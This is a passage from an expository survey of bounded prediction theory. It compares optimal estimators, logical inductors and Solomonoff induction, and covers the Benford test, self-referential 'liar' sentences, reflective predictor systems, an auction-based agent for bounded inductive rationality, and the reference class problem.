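An optimal estimator only has to predict about as well as other efficient algorithms. Other theories of prediction use a target that no efficient algorithm can compute, and sometimes no algorithm at all. The target may be the truth, the prices that a logical inductor approaches, or the predictions of Solomonoff induction.

### What a bounded predictor can match

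An efficient estimator can match the truth on nearly all questions only if the problem has a perfect estimator, so it can't do this for hard-core bits.

Kosoy also studied predictors for a single fixed distribution over questions of every size. In this setting, an optimal predictor always closes the gap with the unbounded ideal as computing time grows. The number 7614829, for example, is equally likely to come up whatever the computing budget j, and optimality concerns only what happens as j grows. A competitor with log j bits of advice can store the answers to about log j yes-or-no questions, and the total probability of the remaining questions tends to zero. The competitor's score therefore tends to zero, and so does any optimal predictor's. On every question with positive probability, the estimate converges to the true answer. Convergence may be very slow, since even at j = 1,000,000 the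 competitor can store only about 20 answers.

A logical inductor sets prices between 0 and 1 for the sentences of a formal theory and revises them each day. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. No polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for such prices and prove that the price of each sentence converges. The limit is 1 if the theory proves the sentence, 0 if the theory refutes it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if it does neither.

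The limit price is therefore the true answer for the licence plate and any other question that a finite calculation settles, so matching it is just as hard for a bounded predictor. The limit price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, such as the continuum hypothesis, isn't a truth value. We could still use that price as the "true answer" in an estimation problem, and Theorem 5.1 then gives an optimal estimator of the limit prices, though its advice may be uncomputable.

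Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, predicts the next bit of a sequence as if the sequence were the output of a universal computer running a program of random bits. A particular program of s bits then has probability 2⁻ˢ. The prediction is the probability that the output continues with a 1, given that it starts with the bits seen so far. For example, if only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with a 0, the first has eight times the weight of the second, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

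If a randomized program of s bits generates the sequence, Solomonoff's mixture gives every outcome at least 2⁻ˢ times the probability that the program gives it. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities therefore add up to at most (s ln 2)/2 on average, however long the sequence is. For s = 100 this bound is about 35, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions are off by 0.1 or more.

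Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can replace it. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. This sequence is also computable, but the predictor's squared error on it is at least 1/4 at every step, so the predictor does no better than always answering 1/2. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the approach as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails. He also questions whether the approach justifies Occam's razor or provides a theoretical ideal for machine learning.

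The predictions also depend on the choice of universal computer, a well-known problem that *Dilemma for Solomonoff prediction* discusses. Changing the computer changes the lengths of programs and therefore their weights. Optimal estimators similarly depend on the distribution of questions, but the person who poses the problem has to state that distribution.

### The first digit of a very large number

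Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum requirement for any fast method of giving probabilities to logical sentences. It concerns the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on:

- 3↑3 is 3³ = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels.

The first two begin with a 2 and a 7. Nobody is likely ever to know the first digit of the third.

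All these numbers are powers of 3. The power 3ᵐ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of m·log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as m grows. Since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103, about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. This is an instance of Benford's law, under which 1 is the most common first digit in many collections of numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that, from the third number onwards, 30.1% is the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability that the number begins with a 1. A method passes the *Benford test* if its estimates for this sequence of sentences converge to log₁₀ 2.

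Anyone can pass the test by writing 30.1% into the program, so the general version requires the right probability for every sequence whose answers look like tosses of a biased coin. An overall frequency isn't enough for a sequence to qualify, because the frequency may be different in a part that someone can pick out. An earlier version of the test, in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the Ackermann numbers A(n), which also grow too fast to compute. But when n is a power of 10, A(n) is too, so its first digit is certainly 1 and the right probability for those sentences was 1. A later post in the series changed the sequence to remove this exception.

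Garrabrant and colleagues define an *irreducible pattern* to rule out such exceptions. Take an infinite set of sentences that a program can recognise within a time limit T, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c with the following property. Let any program of b bits select some of the sentences within the same time limit. Among the first m it selects, for any m ≥ 3, the share r of provable sentences satisfies

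|r − p| < c·b·√(log log m) / √m.

If c = 1 and the program has 100 bits, r may differ from p by about 0.16 among the first million sentences, but only by about 0.002 among the first ten billion. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the results of repeated coin tosses deviate from their average. If independent tosses decided which sentences were provable, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1, which would not be true under any formula that shrinks faster with m.

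The algorithm that passes the general test looks for a suitable reference class. To estimate the probability of the sentence with number N, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each value P, it considers pairs of short programs X and Y that both accept the sentence. X picks out a simple class of sentences, and Y narrows that class to test P. The algorithm counts the sentences in the narrower class that it can prove or refute in the available time, and compares the share that it proved with P. A value does well if, for every Y, some simple class X gives a share close to P.

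Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z answers every objection, because no short program can find a part of the pattern with a very different frequency. If P stays away from p, then Y = Z is an objection that no simple X can answer once N is large. The estimate therefore converges to p. The method takes about T(N)·N⁴·log T(N) steps, so for N = 1,000,000 it takes at least 10²⁴ times as long as the time limit T(N).

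It is only a conjecture that the first digits of 3↑3, 3↑↑3, … form an irreducible pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues also left open whether the method's estimates converge for undecidable sentences, and whether any method could both pass the general test and converge to coherent probabilities. Logical inductors, introduced a year later, have both properties in a slightly different form. Their limit prices are coherent. If the sentences in an easily generated sequence look like tosses of a biased coin with probability p, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. The price of the sentence about a huge number is therefore near 30.1% at first and later tends to 0 or 1.

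### Irreducible patterns and optimal predictors

A reader's comment on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* suggested that the irreducible pattern had a natural counterpart in average-case complexity, and that optimal predictors would pass the corresponding test. Kosoy (2015), in *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, worked this out. An estimation problem is irreducible with expectation α if, for every efficient test A that outputs 0 or 1,

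|E[(f(x) − α)·A(x)]|

is small enough to ignore. So the answers average α on every set that an efficient algorithm can recognise, unless the set is very rare. A hard-core bit is irreducible with expectation 1/2.

Kosoy proves that a problem is irreducible with expectation α exactly when the constant estimate α, suitably rounded, is optimal. Any other optimal predictor for such a problem must be close to α on average. The proof uses thresholds to go from yes-or-no tests to arbitrary stakes, as the proof about reweighted questions does.

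The original test has only one sentence for each n. If n were the size of the question, one bit of advice could give the correct answer, and 30.1% would not be optimal. Kosoy's version therefore uses many questions of each size. We can draw a random k-bit string, read it as a number n, and ask about the nth number in the sequence. There are 2ᵏ such strings, and advice of logarithmic length can cover only a tiny share of them.

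Kosoy also proves that an irreducible pattern in nearly the original sense is irreducible in the new sense. Her version of the original definition allows any function in place of provability, a family of time limits that differ by polynomials, and randomized selection programs. Suppose a test of b bits accepts a share q of the strings of k bits. It selects about q·2ᵏ strings, and their average answer differs from α by at most b/√(q·2ᵏ), ignoring slowly growing factors. Multiplying by q to average over all the strings gives a difference of at most b/√(2ᵏ), which is about 10⁻¹² for k = 100 and b = 1,000.

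The result applies to the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, … only if the conjecture about them holds for time limits slightly above quasi-polynomial. If it does, an optimal predictor would output about 30.1% for nearly every n.

### Why no predictor can dominate its own class

Solomonoff induction *dominates* every computable predictor, meaning that the probability it assigns to the correct sequence is at least a constant times the probability that the other predictor assigns. In general, no predictor that runs in O(f(n)) steps can dominate all others that run within the same bound.

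Let g(n) be the number of times 2 divides n. Suppose the nth bit of a sequence looks like a coin toss to anyone who can't compute it, and that computing it takes about g(n)·2ⁿ steps. A predictor that spends 3·2ⁿ steps on the nth bit has to guess whenever g(n) is 4 or more. A rival that spends 4·2ⁿ steps also gets the bits with g(n) = 4 right, which are bits 16, 48, 80 and so on, one in every 32. After 3,200 bits, the rival is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to have the whole sequence right, and this factor keeps growing. Both predictors run in O(2ⁿ) steps. Whatever constant replaces 3, a predictor with a larger constant does better in the same way. This argument doesn't rule out a predictor that dominates every rival whose running time is of a lower order than its own.

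Optimal estimators avoid this problem because their guarantee is weaker. Domination multiplies probabilities along the sequence, so a small lasting advantage grows without limit. Kosoy and Appel instead compare average scores separately at each question size and budget, and F_uni allows a competing estimator to score better at some budgets.

*Bounded Solomonoff induction three difficulty settings*, a forum post from October 2015, explains how late feedback makes prediction harder. The predictor gets about A(n)² steps for the nth bit, where A grows very fast, and its rivals get about A(n). The post separates three cases:

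- Every bit takes at most A(n+1) steps to compute, so the predictor can calculate all the earlier bits before it predicts the next. The post reports that an algorithm called Subsequence Induction almost completely solves this case.
- Every bit is computable, but the predictor may have to wait a long time to learn it. One of the most valuable properties from the first case is provably impossible here.
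- Some of the calculations never end. This covers the sentences of a formal theory, if provable sentences give a 1, refutable ones give a 0, and the calculation runs forever on the others.

The algorithm for the Benford test works even in the third case. Methods closer to Solomonoff's, which draw random programs and keep those that fit the known bits, have more trouble. According to *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, this selection favors programs that repeat past mistakes to stay consistent with earlier, weaker versions of themselves. The draft proposes judging the programs only on a very sparse set of bits, but its author added that he had already found an error in it.

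### Predicting the output of a random program

Kosoy's bounded Solomonoff induction, also from 2015, turns the prediction of a sequence into an estimation problem. A sampler generates questions about the next bit after a string of k bits:

1. Draw a whole number n at random. The probability that n is at least j is log log(k+3) / log log(j+3), or 1 if this ratio exceeds 1.
2. Draw n random bits as a program and n more as its coin tosses, and run the program for n steps.
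3. If the output has more than k bits, its first k bits are the question. The answer is 1 if the next bit is a 1, and 0 if it is a 0.
4. If the output is too short, record a blank question with the answer 0.

The true answer to a question is the probability that a 1 follows those k bits, given everything random programs might have produced. The estimator that tests short programs on its own examples is optimal for this problem and needs no advice, by a forerunner of Theorem 5.2.

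The distribution of n has an extremely long tail. With logarithms to base 2, half of the draws for k = 1,021 are above 2¹⁰⁰. A real sampler has to stop at its budget, which would need to be about 2 to the power ten billion to omit less than 10% of the distribution.

Kosoy chose this distribution so that slow programs would keep enough weight. The probability of a draw above 2^((log k)ᵐ) is about 1/m for any k. Suppose a randomized program M has s bits and produces its kth bit within that quasi-polynomial time. If the computer reads only as many program bits as it needs, M makes up at least about 2⁻ˢ/m of the draws. Its questions are therefore common enough for a pseudo-invertible reduction, which can multiply a question's weight only by a bounded factor. For s = 40 and m = 2, the factor needed is about two trillion.

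If this reduction works, the same estimator is also optimal for predicting the output of M, even without information about which program M is. Kosoy said this was likely a theorem but had not worked out the details of the proof.

Even then, the estimator would not always match the probabilities that Solomonoff induction approaches. Let h be a one-to-one one-way function, and suppose that M repeatedly draws two random strings u and v, outputs h(u) and v, and then outputs a hidden bit that u and v determine. Because h is one-to-one, h(u) and v also determine the hidden bit, and Solomonoff induction learns to predict it almost perfectly. An optimal estimator assigns it a probability of about 1/2 as long as its budget is too small to invert h.

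M can easily produce the hidden bit because it drew u itself. Kosoy's programs are allowed to remember their coin tosses, whereas a program that computed each bit only from the earlier bits would have to invert h. She expected this to help agents that choose actions by predicted reward. *A problem with resource bounded Solomonoff induction and unpredictable environments* describes such an agent and a betting environment in which it fails. To keep learning, the agent picks its ith action at random with a probability such as 1/(i+1). Kosoy argued that her predictor would lead to the right action in an example of this kind, because the reward there is computable in polynomial time and the estimate would become almost exact.

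### If easy instances of NP are typical

*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves, under a strong assumption, that an efficient algorithm can come close to the true probabilities themselves. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that does so within t steps. The assumption is that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n) for any string x of n bits. The assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on average, as they are in Heuristica.

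Under this assumption, a predictor can forecast the output of an unknown randomized program of s bits that generates m strings within t steps. If m is at least of order s/(ε²δ), then in a randomly chosen round, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted distribution of the next string is within ε of the true one in total variation distance. For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, that means 100,000 rounds times some constant. Solomonoff's bound for predicting single bits has the same formula, with a constant of about 0.35. The predictor's running time can be polynomial in t^(1/δ), so for δ = 0.1 it may grow like t¹⁰ or faster.

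The main obstacle is strings that have a short description but take very long to compute from it. Hirahara and Nanashima call such strings computationally deep, and earlier methods take time exponential in the depth of the string they have to extend. A program of s bits can contain at most about s bits of deep information in its text. If it prints the same deep string repeatedly, only the first copy is hard to predict, because the first copy makes the others easy to describe.

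The algorithm therefore divides the sequence into blocks. It gives the random programs all the earlier blocks as advice and extends only the part of the current block that it has already seen. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, with enough blocks, the average depth of a block given the earlier ones is only of order log t, so the algorithm can extend most blocks in polynomial time. It needs to see part of the current block because a random program can ignore its advice and print any string written into its own code. Without that part, the prediction would put a fixed share of its probability on unrelated strings.

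The result also covers decisions. If the possible estimates are 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, the algorithm can choose one whose expected Brier score is within ε of the best possible in most rounds, even compared with functions that no efficient algorithm can compute. An optimal estimator is compared only with efficient algorithms. But the assumption would mean that one-way functions don't exist, and most cryptographers expect that they do. Without them, there would be no hard-core bits, and a bounded predictor could learn the hidden bits in the last example.

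### What inductors inherit from Solomonoff

Solomonoff's assignment of probabilities to strings is a *semimeasure*, meaning that the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. This happens because some programs stop printing. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this semimeasure with the limit prices of a logical inductor. They add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that appear in none of the theory's axioms, and treat their truth values as the bits of a sequence. There is a positive constant C such that, for every string x, the limit price of the statement that the sequence begins with x is at least C times Solomonoff's probability of x.

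The reverse inequality fails for every constant. A complete and consistent theory that extends arithmetic assigns true or false to every sentence, so we can write it as an infinite sequence of bits. No randomized program has a positive chance of producing such a sequence, so Solomonoff's semimeasure gives the set of these sequences probability zero. The limit prices give the same set a positive probability.

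This concerns only the limit prices, which no algorithm can compute, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility of domination within a class. The prices on any given day may be far from their limits.

A sequence can also follow a simple rule without having a computable source. For example, every second bit may be 0 while the others depend on something that no program in the mixture describes. Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) represents such a rule as a convex set of probability distributions, in this example all those under which every second bit is 0. Given a countable list of such rules, she constructs forecasts that converge to each rule on the list that the true source obeys. The construction adapts the idea behind logical induction, that no gambler in a given collection should be able to exploit the forecasts. The guarantee, like the domination theorem, concerns behavior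 in the limit.

### Optimal estimators or logical inductors

| | Optimal estimators | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A family of bit strings with definite, bounded answers | All sentences of a formal theory, including undecidable ones |
| Rivals | Polynomial-time algorithms with limited coins and advice | Polynomial-time traders |
| Guarantee | No rival has a Brier score lower by more than an allowed error | No trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk |
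| Time per answer | Polynomial, once any advice is available | Finite, but more than polynomial in the day |
| Rate | The fall space limits the errors | No computable rate for all sentences |
| Uniqueness | Two optimal estimators nearly agree on average | Limits agree on decidable sentences but may differ on others |
| Distribution of questions | Necessary | Not necessary |

A logical inductor can't run in polynomial time, because a trader could then compute the day's prices in advance and profit by betting on sentences about them. Its prices can't converge at a computable rate either. If we could compute how many days each price needs to come within any given distance of its limit, we could compute the limit prices. This is impossible because the limit prices are coherent.

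The two guarantees don't imply each other. For example, an exact polynomial-time test of whether a k-bit number is composite could be changed to answer 1/2 for one number of each size, 2^(k−1). This number comes up with probability 2^(−(k−1)), so the error is negligible and the estimator is still optimal. But if its answers were prices, with one size for each day, a trader could buy "2^(k−1) is composite" at 1/2 every day from k = 3 onwards and gain 1/2 each time.

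A logical inductor is too slow to be an optimal estimator. Its guarantee also has a different form, because a trader can trade on only polynomially many sentences a day, while an optimal estimator's average score at size k may cover 2ᵏ questions. Deriving one guarantee from the other would therefore require further assumptions.

Kosoy and Appel mention two earlier ideas that connect betting with bounded estimation. Jack Lutz used betting strategies to define when a sequence looks random to a polynomial-time observer, and Kosoy and Appel leave a formal comparison with their own theory to future work. Zheng studied prediction markets whose traders are polynomial-size circuits. Kosoy and Appel consider this similar to optimal estimation because it also minimises a proper score under computational limits, but they note that Zheng used it only to derive a relation to pseudoentropy, a computational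 version of entropy.

The case for logical inductors rests on their scope. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) stresses that many desirable properties follow from a single criterion (that no efficient trader can exploit the prices), and that people need probabilities when they suspect that two statements are connected but haven't proved it. An inductor can assign a probability to the claim that no odd perfect numbers exist without anyone first choosing a family of similar questions and a distribution over them. But the same criterion allows any probabilities for the first million days, or any other finite number, so it guarantees nothing about a probability that someone wants to use today.

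Optimal estimators suit someone who has to answer many questions of a known kind by a deadline. Their guarantee applies at every question size and, with a fixed-rate fall space, bounds the error at each size up to a constant. Kosoy and Appel's general existence theorems use F_uni, which gives a weaker guarantee. The estimators need a distribution that fairly represents the questions.

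## Predictors that predict themselves and each other

In every estimation problem so far, the true answer did not depend on the estimator's output. This changes when the question is about the estimator itself, or about someone trying to predict it.

### A sentence about its own probability

A reasoner who assigns 40% probability to the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2" makes it true. If she knows her exact estimate, she should then raise it to 100%, which makes the sentence false.

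| Estimate | The sentence is | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 |
| 0.4 | true | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | false | 0.36 |
| 1 | false | 1 |

Suppose a forecaster must estimate the probability that her own estimate is below 1/2. Her squared error will be at least 0.25 whatever she answers, although anyone else who learns her estimate can give the right answer with certainty. This is a probabilistic version of the liar paradox. Formal theories can't avoid it by banning self-referential sentences, because for any computable method of assigning probabilities, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the method gives this sentence a probability below 1/2".

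### Prices that traders cannot place

A logical inductor assigns prices to sentences in such a way that no efficient trader can exploit them. For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's price for it on day n is below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price tends to 1/2 as n grows (Theorem 4.11.2, "Paradox Resistance"). If 1/2 is replaced by another rational number strictly between 0 and 1, the price tends to that number instead.

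To see why, suppose the price is 0.45. The sentence is then true, so a trader who buys a share gains 0.55. If the price is 0.55, she gains as much by selling. A price that was 0.05 away from 1/2 on infinitely many days would therefore give her unlimited profits.

A trader who could switch from selling to buying at exactly 1/2 would gain about 0.50 per share even at a price of 0.4999. The definition of a trader rules this out, because her order has to change continuously with the price. She might buy one share at 0.49 or below, sell one at 0.51 or above, and shift steadily from buying to selling in between. At 0.4999 she buys only a hundredth of a share and gains 0.005, and at 1/2 she doesn't trade at all. Other traders react more sharply and push the price closer to 1/2, but each of them stops trading at some price. Continuity also allows the inductor's algorithm to find suitable prices,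 using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

If the threshold is 80%, the price ends up so close to 0.8 that any efficient trader sees an 80% chance that it is just below and a 20% chance that it is just above. The theorems don't determine which side of the threshold the price is on for a particular day. They guarantee that the share of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, but not that it settles there. Once day n has passed, the nth sentence is about a finished calculation, and its price moves towards 0 or 1.

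### What an inductor knows about itself

The introspection theorem (4.11.1) covers statements such as "today's price of φ is between 0.7 and 0.9", for a sequence of sentences φ that an efficient program can generate. It allows a margin that shrinks to zero over time. The inductor gives the statement a probability close to 1 if the price is inside the range by more than the margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.01, the theorem covers a price of 0.75 but not one of 0.705. It also doesn't cover the paradoxical sentences, because their prices are so close to the threshold that the inductor can keep giving intermediate probabilities to statements about which side they are on.

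An inductor's price on day n is approximately the price it expects to have on a later day, such as day 2n (Theorem 4.12.2). It therefore never keeps a price low for long while expecting to raise it. Similarly, the friend with the licence plate expects further divisions to leave her estimate at 23.7% on average.

The self-trust theorem (4.12.4) is stronger. Roughly, if we assume that an inductor will later give φ a probability above 95%, its current conditional probability for φ is at least about 95%, even if its unconditional probability is low. An important exception arises when φ is about the inductor's own future prices. Let φ be "the inductor's price for φ on day 2n will be below 1/2". If we assume that the later price will be exactly 1/2, φ is false, so the conditional probability should be 0, not 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition with one that takes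 effect gradually as the later price rises past the threshold. If we assume only that the later price will be extremely close to 1/2, the conditional probability is about 1/2. The inductor can thus rely on its future probabilities in general and still predict that they will fail on a paradox.

All of this holds only in the limit and for sequences of sentences. On a given day, an inductor's price for a single sentence may not yet reflect the fact that the sentence is about the inductor's own prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task, and no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do.

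### Estimators that can read each other

Kosoy approached the problem in 2015 through *reflective systems*, which are collections of computations, each with its own distribution of questions. The answer to a question may depend on the estimators for all the computations in the collection, including the estimator that has to answer it. A computation can read the estimators' source code, so it could, for example, run another computation's estimator or check whether its own estimator outputs less than 1/2 at a certain budget.

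The estimators may receive random advice of logarithmic length. The "true answer" to a question is then the answer averaged over all the estimators' advice. An *optimal predictor system* is a set of estimators, one for each computation, each optimal for the answers that result when all of them are in use.

The liar sentence shows the effect of the randomness. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 makes the sentence false, so a competitor that always outputs 0 beats it by 0.25. Suppose instead that all estimates are multiples of 0.001, and that the advice makes the estimator output 0.499 in 49.95% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The sentence is true only when the output is 0.499, so the average answer is 0.4995. Both outputs differ from that average by 0.0005, and no other multiple of 0.001 is closer. A competitor that knew which advice the estimator had received could do better on that run,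 but its task is to predict the average.

Kosoy proves that every reflective system has an optimal predictor system, as long as finitely many of the estimators' programs are enough to determine each answer to any given accuracy. The proof resembles John Nash's proof that games have equilibria:

1. For each computation, question size and budget j, consider all probability distributions over the first j programs.
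2. Once we choose a distribution for every computation, the average answers follow. Some of the j programs then have the lowest expected squared error, and so does any mixture of them.
3. By a fixed-point theorem (Kakutani's, in the version of Glicksberg and Fan), we can choose all the distributions so that each is best given the others.
4. Each estimator receives a program drawn from its distribution as advice. A competitor with more time can still do better at some budgets, but the argument on the log log scale limits how often.

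The errors Kosoy ignores here are averages over budgets, as in F_uni. The theorem doesn't require the answers to be computable, and it gives no efficient way to find the distributions.

A second theorem removes the randomness under stricter conditions. There must be finitely many computations, the answers may depend only on the estimators' outputs, not their code, and a small average change in the outputs must change the answers only a little. The liar sentence fails the last condition because raising the estimate from 0.499 to 0.5 changes the answer from 1 to 0. If the answer were instead 1 minus the average estimate over budgets, a fixed estimate of 1/2 would be correct. The proof relies on the uniqueness of optimal estimates. Since they hardly vary with the advice, we can choose one good advice string for each estimator, and under the last condition this hardly changes the answers.

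### Players who model each other

Kosoy expected these systems to be useful for agents that reason about their successors, with one computation for each successor, but the theorems don't cover this. She did apply them to games in *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*. CDT is causal decision theory, under which an agent compares its actions while treating the other players' choices as given.

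Each player uses a computation that takes a description of the game and one possible action, and estimates the player's expected payoff from that action when the others act on their own estimates. Each player then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Kosoy proves that no player could gain noticeably by switching to another strategy with a somewhat tighter limit on its resources. This is a bounded version of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

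In matching pennies, for instance, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player were predictable, the other would exploit it, so each has to show heads about half the time. They don't need to intend this, because their estimates for heads and tails are nearly equal and which one they show depends on the random advice.

The post also considers players who choose each action with a probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the action's estimated payoff and T is a "temperature". If two actions have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 and T is 0.1, the weights are 64 and 32, so the player takes the better action two-thirds of the time. At T = 0.01, it does so 99.9% of the time. Because these players don't switch suddenly between actions, their estimators can work with fixed advice, as long as T doesn't fall to zero too quickly.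 In the equilibrium they reach, each player maximises its expected payoff plus T times the entropy of its choice.

Kosoy describes such systems as bounded counterparts of reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself.

A commenter hoped the result might show what extremely rational players do in large games, where nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding even approximate equilibria. Kosoy replied that her setting wasn't very relevant because it keeps the number of strategies constant. Her players' difficulty is working out the payoffs, which may depend on a hard calculation.

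### Judging choices by promises kept

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop probabilities and judge an agent by its choices and rewards. Their main example turns the liar sentence into a decision. In every round, an agent chooses between two options:

- Option A pays 0.5.
- Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 otherwise.

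A logically omniscient agent that takes the better option can't exist here. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth 1, so it would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, B would be worth 0, so it would choose A.

In their theory, the agent makes a choice in each round and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

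- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the total of rewards minus promises over these tests must fall without limit.

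The hypothesis "choose A and get 0.5" predicts the reward exactly in every test, so its total stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5 from some round on. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to choose A in nearly every round.

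The hypothesis "choose B and get 1" loses a full point in every test. An agent that estimates 0.5 still has to test it infinitely often, but the tests can become rare. If the agent tests it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 11 tests in the first 1,024 rounds and earns about 0.495 per round. The average loss per round from testing keeps shrinking as the tests become rarer.

Bets on distant digits of π work similarly. Suppose one option pays the value of a binary digit that the agent can't predict, and the other pays a known amount. The agent learns to take the known amount when it is above 1/2 and to bet on the digit when the known amount is below 1/2.

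The promises are necessary because an agent could otherwise test a good policy only in bad rounds. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses one of several numbers and receives that number as its reward. An agent that tries "take the largest" only when all the numbers are small will earn little from it. But if the hypothesis promises a reward equal to the largest number available in each round, the promise holds whichever rounds the agent tests.

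### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent takes the action the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. All hypotheses also receive a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n, so that even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

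The total overestimate can't exceed the total allowances, which add up to about 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. But the tests may come very late. With this allowance, the tenth hypothesis on the list can't bid 0.5 until about 3 × 10²¹ rounds have passed, unless it wins at a lower bid before then.

The agent needs slightly more time than its hypotheses. If it ran within their time limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis. A logical inductor has to be slower than its traders for much the same reason.

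The theory takes its general approach from logical induction, with hypotheses in place of traders. If an agent simply maximises expected utility using an inductor's probabilities, those probabilities can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, without any trader profiting from the error. Random choices would fix this, and Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could construct their agents from inductors with pseudorandom choices. They leave open how to strengthen their criterion so that it implies coherence, as the logical induction criterion does.

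They object to requiring randomness, which Kosoy's estimators generally need. Learners that randomize are commonly judged by whether they have low regret, where regret is the gap between the best available reward and the reward obtained. In a version of Newcomb's problem, where the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice, an agent certain to take the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent certain to take the second earns only 0.25 but has no regret, so this standard ranks it higher. Their own criterion never uses the reward of an option that the agent didn't take.

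This also leads to different behavior in games. Suppose two players each get 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Kosoy's players nearly always defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Two of Oesterheld and colleagues' agents can learn to cooperate in nearly every round. The hypothesis "defect and get 1" fails if each agent tests it only in rounds where the other also defects, because the agent then gets 0.3 instead of 1. But two agents that defect in every round except for increasingly rare tests of cooperation can also satisfy the criterion. The theorem guarantees each player an average of at least 0.3, the amount it can secure alone, and almost any outcome that gives both players more is possible for some pair of agents.

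## What the theory says about a single question

An optimal estimator's guarantee holds on average over many numbers, so it allows any estimate for the single number on the licence plate that the friend is betting on. The best estimate also depends on the distribution the questions are drawn from, which can't be determined from one number. This is the most serious objection to the theory, which was meant to explain why about 24% is a good estimate for the plate.

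### One number, two estimates

Let N be a 600-digit product of two large primes, and suppose that N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Its two prime factors then leave the same remainder, either 1 or 3, and nobody knows an efficient way to find out which. Suppose N could have come from either of two programs. Program A draws both primes at random, and Program B draws each prime so that it leaves remainder 1 with probability 90%.

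| Program | Both factors leave 1 | Both factors leave 3 | Best estimate that N's factors leave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 81% | 1% | 98.8% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two, since the remaining pairs of primes give a number with remainder 3. Each estimate is calibrated. If no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing on A's numbers, each is also optimal for its own program, even though N has the same factors whichever program produced it.

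Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many groups with different death rates, and it isn't obvious which rate is her own chance of dying this year. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a question of arithmetic, the narrowest class contains only the question itself, so the frequency of "yes" answers in it is 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel include the distribution in the definition of an estimation problem, so somebody has to choose it before the theory can be applied.

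Someone who thinks the two programs are equally likely could use an equal mixture of them as the distribution. The estimate for N would then be 1.06/1.32, or about 80%. But she would have to justify the equal weights in the same way.

### How far the replies go

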